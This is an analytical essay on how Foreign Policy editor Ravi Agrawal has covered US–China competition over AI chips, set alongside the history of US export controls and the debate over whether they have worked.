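# Ravi Agrawal on US–China technology competition, chips and the AI race

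## Agrawal's role and the dispute over chips

Ravi Agrawal is a journalist and the editor in chief of *Foreign Policy*, an American magazine about world affairs. He also hosts FP Live, the magazine's video interview show and podcast, which he launched in 2022. In both jobs, he has covered the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI) and the computer chips it runs on. He has sometimes addressed the subject under his own name, but more often he has asked other people about it.

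Agrawal joined CNN International in 2006 and helped launch the evening programme *Connect the World* in London. From 2011 to 2014 he worked in New York as senior producer of *Fareed Zakaria GPS*, a Sunday programme on world affairs, and from 2014 to 2017 he ran CNN's New Delhi bureau. *Foreign Policy* hired him as managing editor in April 2018 and made him editor in chief in November 2020. His book *India Connected* (2018) is about how smartphones have changed Indian life, not about who makes their components. Each week on FP Live he talks to people *Foreign Policy* calls "leading foreign-policy thinkers and practitioners", and subscribers can watch live and send in questions.

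### Why chips became a matter of foreign policy

AI became a diplomatic issue largely because building it depends on advanced chips. A modern AI model begins as a huge set of numerical settings with arbitrary values. To train it, developers feed it text, images or other data, measure its errors and repeatedly adjust the settings to reduce them. This takes so much arithmetic that they spread it across thousands of linked graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Running the finished model for users takes more of the same chips. Computing power, the capacity to do both jobs, therefore depends on how many chips a developer has and how good they are.

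A government can hope to count advanced chips, tax them or stop them at a port, because they are physical objects that very few factories can make. Research papers and code are harder to control because they cross borders in seconds. FDD Action is an advocacy group linked to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls. It calls computing power "the strategic asset" and points to the stages of production where the United States and its allies hold a choke point (FDD Action, 2026).

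Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the 2026 disputes, shows where those choke points are. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chip with specialised software, a field in which American firms are strong. It has no factory that could make the chip, so production falls to Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes. TSMC depends on equipment from other companies. The Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, while American and Japanese firms supply much of the equipment that deposits and etches thin films of material. Japanese firms also sell photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that the printing requires. The chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a South Korean speciality, and a packaging step that joins the memory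 to the processor.

*China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts China's share of world capacity for mature, commodity chips at about half. For advanced chips, China relies more on foreign suppliers. FDD (2026) lists Japanese photoresist among the imports that Chinese chipmakers rely on, and notes that ASML was still servicing its high-end machines in China until April 2024. American toolmakers have also been large suppliers. Their direct sales to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, and were still $4.2 billion in 2024, two years into the controls, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

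Beijing has tried to end this dependence for more than a decade. In 2014 it set a goal of building a world-leading industry in every part of the chain by 2030, and its policy of self-reliance means replacing foreign chips, tools and software with Chinese ones. CSIS cites a projection by the market researcher TrendForce that domestic products would reach 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026. Manufacturers elsewhere also depend on China for germanium, gallium and rare earth magnets, and Beijing has used controls on these exports to retaliate.

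### US export controls from 2022 to December 2026

Export controls are US rules that ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. Here the goods are advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. Under the first Trump administration, BIS worked mostly company by company, adding Chinese firms such as Huawei to a list of buyers for whom exporters need a licence. In 2020 it also claimed authority over any firm in the world that used American technology to make chips for Huawei. That claim has been important to the controls since then because it lets US rules apply to factories in places such as Taiwan.

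On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration shifted its export controls from named companies to China as a whole. The new rules required licences to send China advanced AI chips, goods for supercomputers, and equipment for factories that could make chips at or above set levels of sophistication (for processors, the "16 or 14 nanometre" generation and newer). Americans also needed a licence to help such factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement that day, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, gives military uses, including weapons of mass destruction, as the main reason for the rules and human rights abuses as another.

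The rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, so for China the company made the A800 and H800, which exchange data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS restricted those chips too, and the next month Nvidia announced another set for China, including the H20, a cut-down H100. The US government also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to bring their limits on chipmaking machines into line with its own. In December 2024 it extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory and 140 more Chinese or China-linked entities. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into three tiers, with China in the lowest.

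The second Trump administration tightened controls on chip exports and then loosened them. In spring 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, which stopped sales. In May it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and in August it approved H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. President Trump made a larger reversal in December, when he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, then its second-best AI chip, in return for 25 percent. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within US export limits, but the H200 was well above them, and until then BIS had reviewed requests to export it under a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refused them by default.

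Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, officials instead judge applications for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips case by case. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American customers' orders, and may send China no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to US customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test each shipment. Because of this testing, chips from Taiwan now enter the United States on their way to China, and the government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls the legality of this debatable, since a US statute bars fees in connection with export licences and the Constitution forbids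 taxes on exports.

For much of 2026, Beijing restricted the chips more tightly than Washington did. China let the first H200s in only in August, for ByteDance and Tencent, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, according to AsiaOne, about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong waiting for Chinese approval. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products to China in the previous quarter and had now stopped shipping them, but she gave no reason for the halt.

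Two days later a new American rule on renting computing power took effect. Chinese companies had been able to use restricted chips without importing them, by buying time in data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round the existing limits. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply chips if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million points on the bureau's scale of processing performance. A cluster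 of a little over 570 chips, each just under January's ceiling of 21,000 points, would reach it, and that is small by the standards of AI training. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers, and it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

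None of the changes Morrison Foerster lists affects the January policy on the H200. So in early December 2026 a firm in China may import that chip if Washington licenses the sale and Beijing admits it, though Nvidia is not shipping any. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for faster chips, and a large block of computing power in a foreign data centre now also needs a licence. The reversals on the H20 and H200 did not loosen the limits on chipmaking machines.

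### The two camps

There is dispute over how far all this has slowed China, and over the aim. The hawkish camp wants the United States to keep the largest possible AI lead over China, chiefly by restricting chips and chipmaking tools. A clear example is McGuire (2025), a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who testified to a House subcommittee in favour of stronger controls.

The cooperative camp puts reducing shared AI dangers, through talks or agreements with China, ahead of the size of the US lead. Its members may still accept some chip controls, but they put reducing those dangers first when the two aims conflict.

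The Congressional Research Service records a third position, held by people who want to sell China more chips so that American firms stay competitive and Chinese ones stay reliant on them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang lobbied for months for the H200 decision, but that did not make him an advocate of cooperation on AI safety.

### How to read an interviewer's record

McGuire's position is clear because he gave his opinion to Congress. Agrawal's is harder to identify because he makes many of his public remarks as a host, and hosts speak for several reasons besides giving their own opinions.

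Agrawal's signed writing is the best evidence of his views. In the spring of 2026 he published columns such as "Trump Is Losing the War in Iran", and several FP Live episodes included a separate segment in which, according to the show's notes, "Ravi offers his read" on the news. In one edition that May, a producer, Dana Sherne, put the audience's questions to him. His spoken verdicts deserve nearly as much weight as a signed column. They also show that he does not think his job requires him to withhold his opinions, so if he gives no verdict on some question about chips, professional neutrality alone will not explain it. The editor's notes he signs to introduce issues of the magazine, such as the 2023 issue on AI, need more careful reading. He writes them partly to present other people's essays, so a sentence that summarises a contributor's argument is weak evidence of his own view.

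Introductions to interviews are weaker evidence of Agrawal's views, though they show what he thinks the audience should worry about and which facts he takes as settled. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the episode notes described the president as having left "with little to show for it". That judgement appeared under the name of Agrawal's show, but the notes are unsigned and a colleague may have written them. Other introductions only summarise the guest's thesis. When the Harvard professor Stephen Walt came on to argue that the United States was acting like a rogue state, the notes attributed the claim to Walt, so it is not evidence of Agrawal's own view.

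A hard question from Agrawal is limited evidence of his own views. A good interviewer raises the objection each guest would least like to hear, so a hawk may get a hard question only because the guest is a hawk. On FP Live, the question may not even be Agrawal's, since subscribers can submit their own. The premise of a question is better evidence. Asking who is winning the AI race assumes that there is a race. This is race framing, which means describing US and Chinese AI development as a contest that one country wins and the other loses. Even then, a host may just be using a common phrase. The evidence that Agrawal himself sees a race is stronger if he brings the same premise to guests who disagree with one another, or keeps using it after a guest has rejected it.

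A guest's answer is evidence only of the guest's view, unless Agrawal says he agrees. His choice of guests shows whom he considers worth an hour of his subscribers' time, and over many episodes it could show that he favors certain views.

The essays Agrawal publishes also can't be assumed to express his own views. As editor in chief, he is responsible for hundreds of them and cannot agree with them all. For example, *Foreign Policy* published both "Vladimir Putin Is Much Weaker Than You Think", by Christian Caryl, and "Don't Fall for Rumors of Putin's Weakness", by Sean Wiswesser, which appear together on the reading list for a May 2026 episode.

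The meaning of a remark about "selling chips to China" also depends on its date, because the rules kept changing. In August 2025 it referred to the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to satisfy US export rules. By January 2026 it would have referred to the much more powerful H200. Since November 2026 the debate has been about whether Chinese companies may rent such chips in Malaysia.

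## What Agrawal has said in his own voice

Agrawal gave his fullest known account of AI and chips in the editor's note to the Summer 2023 issue of Foreign Policy, called "The Scramble for AI". OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the American controls on chip sales to China were less than a year old. He described the issue as his team's early attempt to understand how AI was affecting geopolitics.

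### The 2023 editor's note

Agrawal wrote that public discussion of AI had focused on subjects such as jobs and paid less attention to foreign policy. He expected that to change because of chips. Leading AI systems need huge amounts of computing power, and therefore top-end chips, a market he thought "only a handful of companies and countries" controlled. He concluded that the scramble for AI was having "a profound impact on global power" and that semiconductors were "already shaping wars, cyberattacks, alliances, and more".

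Agrawal makes all these claims himself, without crediting any contributor. He is right about the market, given the positions of TSMC and ASML. His claim about global power also assumes, without saying so, that governments can use a company's dominance of a market for their own ends. Washington had done this in October 2022, but his passage on chips does not mention it.

He is also vague about effects. By "alliances" he probably meant those with Japan and the Netherlands, which the United States had been pressing to limit their sales of chipmaking machines. By "wars" he may have meant Ukraine, because the United States and its allies cut off chip sales to Russia after the 2022 invasion. His reference to cyberattacks is harder to explain, since they mostly exploit flaws in software.

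None of this commits him to a policy. Hawks, people who favor cooperation, and Nvidia can all accept that a few countries control advanced chips. Hawks will want to use that control against China, while those who favor cooperation can still worry more about accidents and Nvidia can still ask for permission to sell.

The note then turns to the contributors, and it becomes harder to tell Agrawal's views from theirs. He reports that the lead essay, by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares the contest over AI to the nuclear race of the last century. In the next two sentences he writes, without attribution, that competition will "likely mean a sprint to secure the materials" for computing hardware, and that it will create "a world of haves and have-nots".

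Agrawal was most likely passing on those forecasts from Scharre without seeing any reason to distance himself from them. They read as his own in isolation, but they come in the middle of a paragraph about Scharre's essay, and journalists often drop "he argues" once they have named the person arguing. Agrawal hedged the sprint for materials with "likely" but did not hedge the divide between countries.

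Agrawal doesn't say who the have-nots are. In nuclear politics, the term refers to the many states without the bomb, and on that model the have-nots of AI would be most of the world. But American policy was also trying to make China a have-not, at least for the best chips. Agrawal doesn't call the divide unfair or useful, so his forecast can't be read as criticism of the export controls or as support for them.

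He reveals more when he recommends the essay, writing that "thankfully" for subscribers, Scharre has a strategy for "winning—and regulating—this race". Agrawal assumes that there is a race and that it can be won. The recommendation is mostly a light-hearted sales pitch and does not amount to an endorsement of Scharre's strategy. The title he gave the issue fits the race framing slightly less well, because a scramble, like the European scramble for Africa, has many participants and no finishing line.

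He then asks whether the United States will stay ahead of China, and answers that this "might be the wrong question". He credits that objection to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who would rather ask how Washington can make catastrophic AI accidents less likely in its dealings with China. Agrawal repeats Scharre's term "race" in his own sentences, but presents the case against that framing only as the two scholars' view. This suggests that he found the race framing natural in 2023, but the evidence is weak because Scharre had the lead essay and an editor's note normally takes its vocabulary from the lead.

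The other essays he introduces have less to do with China. Stanley McChrystal, the retired general who led US forces in Afghanistan, and the AI specialist Anshu Roy write about software that predicts the outcome of battles. Agrawal says the task is to have AI used in war planning "the right way and by the right actors", but he doesn't say who those actors are. Alondra Nelson, a former science and technology official in the Biden administration, writes about regulation.

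### Taiwan and the chips

Agrawal's most specific claim in the note is that the question of Taiwan's independence is "intractable in part because" the island produces nearly 90 percent of the world's high-end chips. He lists the question among the main disagreements between the United States and China. He attributes the claim to no one else, so it is his own, and it deserves testing.

The figure is close to common estimates at the time if "high-end chips" means the most advanced processors, but it would be wrong for memory chips, where South Korean firms lead. "Independence" is also imprecise, because the US government's stated policy in 2023 was not to support independence for Taiwan. Washington and Beijing disagree about whether China may take the island by force, and about how far the United States may go in arming and defending it.

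The larger difficulty is that the dispute over Taiwan is older than the chip industry. The Chinese Communist Party has claimed Taiwan since 1949, when the Nationalist government lost the civil war and fled there. In 1950 President Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait. Mainland forces began shelling islands held by the Nationalists in 1954, four years before anyone built an integrated circuit. The United States moved its embassy from Taipei to Beijing in 1979, and Congress responded with a law that provides for selling Taiwan defensive weapons. Morris Chang founded TSMC, the company behind Agrawal's 90 percent figure, only in 1987, and it did not pull ahead of Intel in the most advanced processors until the late 2010s.

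Chips therefore can't explain why the dispute began, or why nobody settled it in its first half-century. The phrase "in part" can support a narrower claim, that chips now add to the reasons neither side gives way. This is plausible for the United States, because Nvidia relies on TSMC's factories, and a Chinese takeover or blockade could stop the supply of the chips American AI companies depend on. Any American president considering a settlement on Beijing's terms would have to weigh that risk, which did not exist in 1979.

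For China it is less clear. The factories look valuable, but they need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American parts and software, and those supplies would probably stop after an invasion. Chinese manufacturers also buy large numbers of Taiwanese chips and would lose them in a war. People in Taiwan call this protection the "silicon shield". If it works, chips make an invasion less likely but don't bring a settlement any closer.

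Chips are probably a small part of why the dispute over Taiwan is so hard to settle, although they are a large part of what the rest of the world would lose if it turned into a war. Agrawal's sentence does not separate these two points. TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona. If it made most of them there, Washington might care somewhat less about Taiwan, but Beijing's claim would not weaken, because it rests on sovereignty and an unfinished civil war. Nor would people in Taiwan become keener on rule from Beijing.

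Even if he is right, the claim doesn't settle the debate over export controls. A hawk could use it to argue for keeping the best Taiwanese chips away from China. An opponent could reply that China has less to lose by attacking Taiwan if it can't buy those chips. Agrawal makes neither argument in the note.

### "A new arms race of sorts"

In July 2023 Agrawal invited Scharre onto FP Live to discuss the essay, and in his introduction he spoke of "a new arms race of sorts". He had left the nuclear comparison to Scharre in the editor's note, but here he made a military comparison himself, softened by "of sorts". He was introducing Scharre's thesis, so the phrase may partly reflect Scharre's view. Still, "arms race" is a stronger description of a rivalry between two powers than "scramble", the word he had chosen for the magazine's cover theme.

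Both hawks and supporters of cooperation can call the AI competition an arms race, so Agrawal's use of the term does not show that he wanted the United States to win it. In an arms race, each side builds because it fears what the other is building, and both can end up poorer and in more danger. During the Cold War, some people concluded that their country should build faster, and others that it should negotiate limits.

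The written announcement of the episode, Foreign Policy's *What AI Means for Global Power*, goes further than Agrawal's own phrase. It includes the question "Who will win the AI race?" and describes the race to dominate technology as "a primary geopolitical concern", which it contrasts with the public's interest in productivity and jobs, much as Agrawal had done in his note. The announcement is unsigned, so he may have written it or a colleague may have borrowed from him. The question about who will win is therefore better evidence of how the magazine advertised the subject than of what its editor believed.

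### Questions from readers, and minerals

In August 2023 Agrawal took questions from the audience, including one about US trade policy towards China and another about whether generative AI and deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) were a serious risk to democracies. Foreign Policy published a written summary of the topics, but his answers are only in the recording. AI came up as a possible threat to elections and public debate, and the summary gives no sign that he discussed chips or export controls. His answer on trade could easily have covered the controls, since President Biden had that month ordered limits on American investment in Chinese chips and AI.

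Agrawal took readers' questions again in November 2025 and wrote an article that year on critical minerals, the materials that governments regard as essential and easy to cut off. Neither is known to include a judgment on chip sales. These minerals are relevant to chips, as China's curbs on gallium and germanium show. But the article is poor evidence of a new interest, because the 2023 note already contained a prediction of a sprint for the materials in computing hardware, and the announcement of the Scharre episode included a question about what the AI race would mean for mining.

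### Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026

The summit between Trump and Xi Jinping was an obvious occasion for Agrawal to talk about chips, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang had travelled to Beijing for it. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that, reportedly, no H200 chips had reached China by then, despite reports of American export licences.

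Agrawal (2026) began *What Happened When Trump Met Xi* by quoting a diplomat who had summed up the summit to him as "Beans and Boeings", meaning the soybeans and aircraft parts that China might buy. His choice to open with the diplomat's joke suggests that he thought the summit had achieved little. He called the US–China relationship the most important of the century, and did not mention AI or chips in the introduction.

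His guest, the Harvard historian Rana Mitter, brought them up in reply to the first question. Mitter pointed to the presence of Huang and Elon Musk, and suggested that talks about managing AI might become what talks about nuclear weapons had been for Nixon and Mao. Agrawal did not follow up the point about AI. He said he loved the "four Bs", a list of words beginning with B that Mitter had just completed with "buoyancy", and asked what China's foreign minister had meant by "strategic stability". An interviewer can follow up only one thing at a time, so this shows only what interested him at that moment. Scharre had compared AI to a nuclear race, while Mitter compared it to nuclear diplomacy, and Agrawal did not choose between the two comparisons.

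He also gave his own opinions on the show that month. His monologue in the 12 May episode was about Trump's visit to Beijing, but Foreign Policy's published notes list only its subject and don't mention AI or chips. A week later, in the episode with Mitter, he argued in his own segment that the Iran war might be Trump's greatest failure, and he had a signed column on the same theme. That episode's reading list included four articles by other people about China or the summit, while Agrawal's only article on the list was the one about Iran.

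In August 2026 he talked about his work in Columbia Journalism Review's *Ravi Agrawal on covering the world beyond Washington* (2026). He called *Foreign Policy* nonpartisan and said it had been "very critical of the Biden administration". This general remark doesn't show an objection to that administration's chip controls, since the criticism could have been about other policies, such as withdrawing from Afghanistan or arming Israel. He also argued that a story which matters in another part of the world "is important in and of itself", whatever it means for Washington. His 2023 sentence on Taiwan falls short of that standard, because it treats the island as a source of chips and a subject of disagreement between the United States and China, and mentions only the number of people who live there.

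### No stated position on export controls

Agrawal has no known public position on export controls. In the statements described here, he does not say whether the October 2022 rules were wise, whether Trump should have let Nvidia sell the H200, or whether Chinese companies should be able to rent restricted chips abroad. He has discussed chips with guests who have firm views, including Scharre and Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, but their answers are not evidence of his own views.

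There is no known statement in which Agrawal revises something he said in 2023, such as the claim about Taiwan or the phrase about an arms race. His subjects did change. In 2023 he built a whole issue around AI and talked about an arms race, while in the spring of 2026 he introduced a US–China summit with soybeans and wrote columns about Iran. But this doesn't show that he changed his mind, because the 2023 issue's theme dictated its subject, and the United States had gone to war with Iran in February 2026, which would have changed what any foreign affairs editor wrote about.

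## The case for restricting China's access to chips

Two of Agrawal's guests, Paul Scharre and Chris Miller, have set out much of the reasoning that supporters of export controls rely on. Supporters argue that AI will add greatly to a country's military and economic power, that the best AI needs huge amounts of computing power, and that China can't make enough advanced chips to supply that power. They conclude that the United States and its allies can stay ahead by refusing to sell China those chips and the machines that make them.

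Someone could accept the first three steps and still reject the last. The last step works only if officials can enforce the rules, the rules don't drive China to catch up sooner, and Beijing's retaliation doesn't do more harm than the lead is worth.

### Scharre and the nuclear comparison

Scharre worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon before he joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In his book *Four Battlegrounds*, which TIME quotes, he warns that if the United States moves slowly, it "could cede military dominance in a critical new technology" to China. His 2023 *Foreign Policy* essay, excerpted in CNAS's *AI’s Gatekeepers Aren’t Prepared for What’s Coming* (2023), opens with two precedents: nuclear weapons, which split the world into "haves and have-nots", and the Industrial Revolution, which let Europe pull ahead and colonise other continents. The unattributed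 phrase about haves and have-nots in Agrawal's editor's note was therefore Scharre's.

The two precedents support different policies. A state either has the bomb or doesn't, so it makes sense to keep the materials scarce. Industrial power came from decades of building factories, railways and steamships, and the best steam engine was of little value to a country with few uses for it. If AI is more like steam, the US lead will depend on how well American companies and armed forces use AI, and denying chips to China will matter less.

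Scharre argues that AI used to spread easily because anyone could download open-source models, but that large models such as ChatGPT are concentrating power in the few companies that can afford the hardware. He leaves open whether AI will stay in a few hands, like nuclear weapons, or spread widely, like smartphones. According to Foreign Policy's summary of his FP Live interview, he argued that governments should manage the spread of AI models by controlling access to hardware, much as the world managed the spread of nuclear weapons.

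The comparison works better for chip factories than for models. Limits on hardware can restrict who trains the next model, but they can't take back one a company has already published.

Scharre is also concerned about more than China. He writes in the essay that today's best models are unsafe and that no one knows how to make them reliably safe. That December, *Foreign Policy* reporter Rishi Iyengar (2023) summed up the essay as a warning that governments can't stand aside while big companies build ever more powerful models. A policy to limit who has dangerous AI systems would have to restrict many buyers, some of them friendly, while preserving an American lead mainly requires restricting China. Controls on chips for China serve both aims, so Scharre can support hardware controls without caring only about who is ahead.

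### Miller's interview in December 2024

Miller, a historian at Tufts University, had explained Taiwan's chip industry on FP Live by mid-2023, and he returned in December 2024, a month after Trump's re-election. In his introduction to the transcript, *How Trump’s Return Will Impact the Chip Wars*, Agrawal called the battle over computing power "one of the central arenas for competition in the 21st century". He wrote this under his own name, and it comes close to accepting the second step of the argument. He does not say there whether Washington should restrict sales.

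Miller's answers mostly support the third step. He said that Taiwan makes 99 percent of the chips used to train AI systems, and that China spends as much on imported chips as on imported oil. Five companies, none of them Chinese, make the most advanced tools for chip factories. China's best factories use these tools too, because China is even further behind in making them than in making chips. Miller overstated Nvidia's reach when he named Google among the companies whose leading models depend on Nvidia chips, since Google trains its main models on chips it designs itself. But Taiwan's TSMC makes those chips too, so his point about Taiwan still holds.

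Miller measured the gap using the processor in Huawei's newest smartphone. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had produced it with a manufacturing process that TSMC pioneered around 2018, which put SMIC five or six years behind. Miller then applied Moore's law, which he described as a doubling of chips' computing capability roughly every two years. A six-year lag amounts to three doublings, so the best Taiwanese chip would have about eight times the capability of the best Chinese one. With a five-year lag, the factor is a little under six.

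If China stays six years behind, it stays behind by a factor of eight, however much its chips improve. Cutting the lag to four years would reduce that factor to four.

This is only a rough guide. Moore's original observation was about the number of components on a chip, and a chip's usefulness for AI also depends on its design, memory and software. The factor of eight also compares single chips. A Chinese company could link eight weaker chips to do the work of a better one, if it could get that many and was willing to pay for the extra electricity. The factor doesn't measure what the controls achieved, either. SMIC was years behind TSMC well before October 2022, and the Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. The controls' effect is the difference between the present gap and the gap there would have been without them, and no one can observe that second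 gap.

Miller called the rules "full of loopholes". They let toolmakers ship a machine to a Chinese factory that promises not to make cutting-edge chips, but ban the same machine for the cutting-edge factory next door. He suspected that some Chinese firms were lying about what they did with the equipment. He still thought the rules had had "a real effect", because the heads of Chinese companies say openly that they have more trouble getting chips than their American rivals, and because smugglers find it worthwhile to bring chips in.

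The smuggling shows that Chinese buyers want foreign chips badly enough to pay extra and take risks. It also shows that some chips get past the controls, and without an estimate of how many, we can't judge which matters more. Miller described keeping the largest possible lead over China as the US government's aim, and said the controls had helped somewhat. In the published transcript, he doesn't say whether the aim is right.

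### What Agrawal asked Miller

In *Foreign Policy*'s condensed transcript, Agrawal began by asking why anyone should care where chips come from, then asked how far behind China was and "how successful" the US restrictions had been. With that last question, he left open whether the restrictions had worked but took their goal for granted. When Miller replied that the rules were full of loopholes, Agrawal moved on to tariffs without asking how to close the loopholes or whether trying to was worthwhile.

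His wording in the final question is more hawkish. He asked how China was preparing for Trump, given "its desire to build supremacy in chip production". Miller didn't take up the word "supremacy" and talked instead about self-sufficiency, a more modest goal, since a country can want to stop depending on foreign chips without wanting to dominate the market. Agrawal may have meant nothing by the stronger word.

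The only harm from AI that Agrawal raised was environmental. He asked where countries would find the energy for data centres, and said there were "clear climate consequences to this discussion". Miller pushed back a little, saying restricting trade wouldn't necessarily hurt the climate. Agrawal didn't ask about AI accidents or talks with China, although Biden and Xi had agreed the month before that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was natural enough to leave out accidents, since Miller is an expert on the chip industry and the subject was Trump's return. But a question about diplomacy would have fitted, because Agrawal did ask how Beijing would respond to the new administration.

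### Dan Wang's doubts about China

In mid-2023, soon after Secretary of State Antony Blinken visited Beijing, Agrawal had asked another guest, Dan Wang, whether the restrictions were working. Wang was then a technology analyst at the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics and had lived in China from 2017 to 2022. Foreign Policy's summary of the interview describes him as pessimistic about China's long-term economic rise and unconvinced that its technological rise is inevitable. The summary doesn't give his view of the controls, and his pessimism doesn't imply one. A hawk could conclude from it that outside pressure might affect the outcome, while a critic could see little point in making sacrifices to hold back a country that is likely to falter anyway.

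Wang's other work from that year makes him harder to cite in support of the hawks. According to the Atlantic Council, he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China had overtaken the United States in many industries that rely on advanced manufacturing, because its workers and engineers had learned by doing. He later told a Hoover Institution programme that China's manufacturing capacity and rapid electrification were giving it a growing edge.

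If Wang is right about learning by doing, the third step of the argument may hold only temporarily. Chipmaking depends heavily on practice, and Huawei and SMIC get more of it with every order that Nvidia can't fill. But batteries, one of China's great successes, are an imperfect guide to chips, because battery makers could buy or build the machines they needed, while SMIC can't buy ASML's best ones.

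### Have the controls worked?

The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* describes how the United States under Biden sought to stay several generations ahead in semiconductors and AI. Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser. The controls have come much closer to achieving his aim in chips than in AI models.

The best evidence on chips is Huawei's output. In June 2025 the national security specialist Divyansh Kaushik said on a technology talk show that TSMC had shipped about 2.9 million dies for Huawei before the controls tightened, according to TBPN's digest of the interview, *National security advisor Divyansh Kaushik on AI diffusion to the Gulf* (2025). A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The shipments were enough for 900,000 to 1 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Kaushik put yields at around 20 percent, or one working die in five, and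 the technology at seven years behind Nvidia's. By Miller's rule, seven years is three and a half doublings, or a factor of about eleven.

So a large part of Huawei's supply came from Taiwan, which supports the claim that China couldn't make enough itself, but also shows how badly enforcement had failed. The Star's *The China trade deal can’t go soft on chips* (2025), an opinion column in favour of the controls, says that Huawei used shell companies to get prohibited chips and calls evasion the main problem with the policy.

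Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. McGuire, the former White House official who testified for tighter controls, rejected that in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, arguing that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that there are signs the controls are working. Both men have a stake in the dispute, since Nvidia wants to sell in China and McGuire helped run the policy he defends. But Huang's claim is very hard to reconcile with a 20 percent yield.

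China could face a severe shortage of AI chips even if domestic products reach half of its market in 2026, as projected, because the domestic share also rises when imports fall.

China's position could improve if it could build its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML sells. McGuire discussed reports of a Chinese prototype in CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use the machines for high-volume production until about 2019. China may be quicker because it knows the method works, but it would still have a lot of work to do to get from a prototype to a factory full of reliable machines.

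The evidence on models is much less favourable to the hawks. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within a week its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says that Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in a day and that the release made people reassess their assumptions about the competition. If a company with restricted access to chips could come so close to OpenAI, perhaps computing power mattered less than Washington had thought.

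Supporters of the controls drew nearly the opposite lesson. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member then at Georgetown University, said that lifting the ban would be a "huge victory" for China and DeepSeek (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*). They had a fair point about the timing. DeepSeek used the H800, which was legal to export until October 2023, so its success was partly a result of weak rules.

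That defence becomes less convincing as time passes. At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models are still only some months behind the leading American ones, while Chinese chips are years behind. Chinese developers have closed much of the gap by using their chips efficiently, learning from published research and renting computing power abroad. A chip shortage probably hurts them more in serving many customers or running many experiments at once than in training one excellent model. The second step of the argument is therefore true but weaker than it sounds, because computing power limits AI but does not determine the size of the lead.

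No one has tested strict controls for long, either. Washington let H20 sales resume in 2025, and security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the move "a strategic misstep" in a letter to the commerce secretary, quoted by Phenomenal World (2025). *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), a June 2026 podcast episode with McGuire, featured the complaint that Canadians couldn't use certain American models while the chips that make them could go to China through loopholes. A hawk can blame this leniency for the small gap between American and Chinese models. But leaks and reversals have been constant since 2022, so a realistic case for controls has to allow for them.

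### Whether controls speed up self-reliance

Critics argue that the restrictions are self-defeating. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, accepts that they have created friction for China but says they have also accelerated its push for self-sufficiency and strengthened rivals to American technology. Paul Triolo, an analyst of China's technology industry, told AI Proem that China had responded with a broad engineering effort across chips, tools, packaging, memory, software and cloud computing. On this view, comparing one Huawei chip with one Nvidia chip is too narrow, because Huawei can make up for weaker chips in how it connects and programs them.

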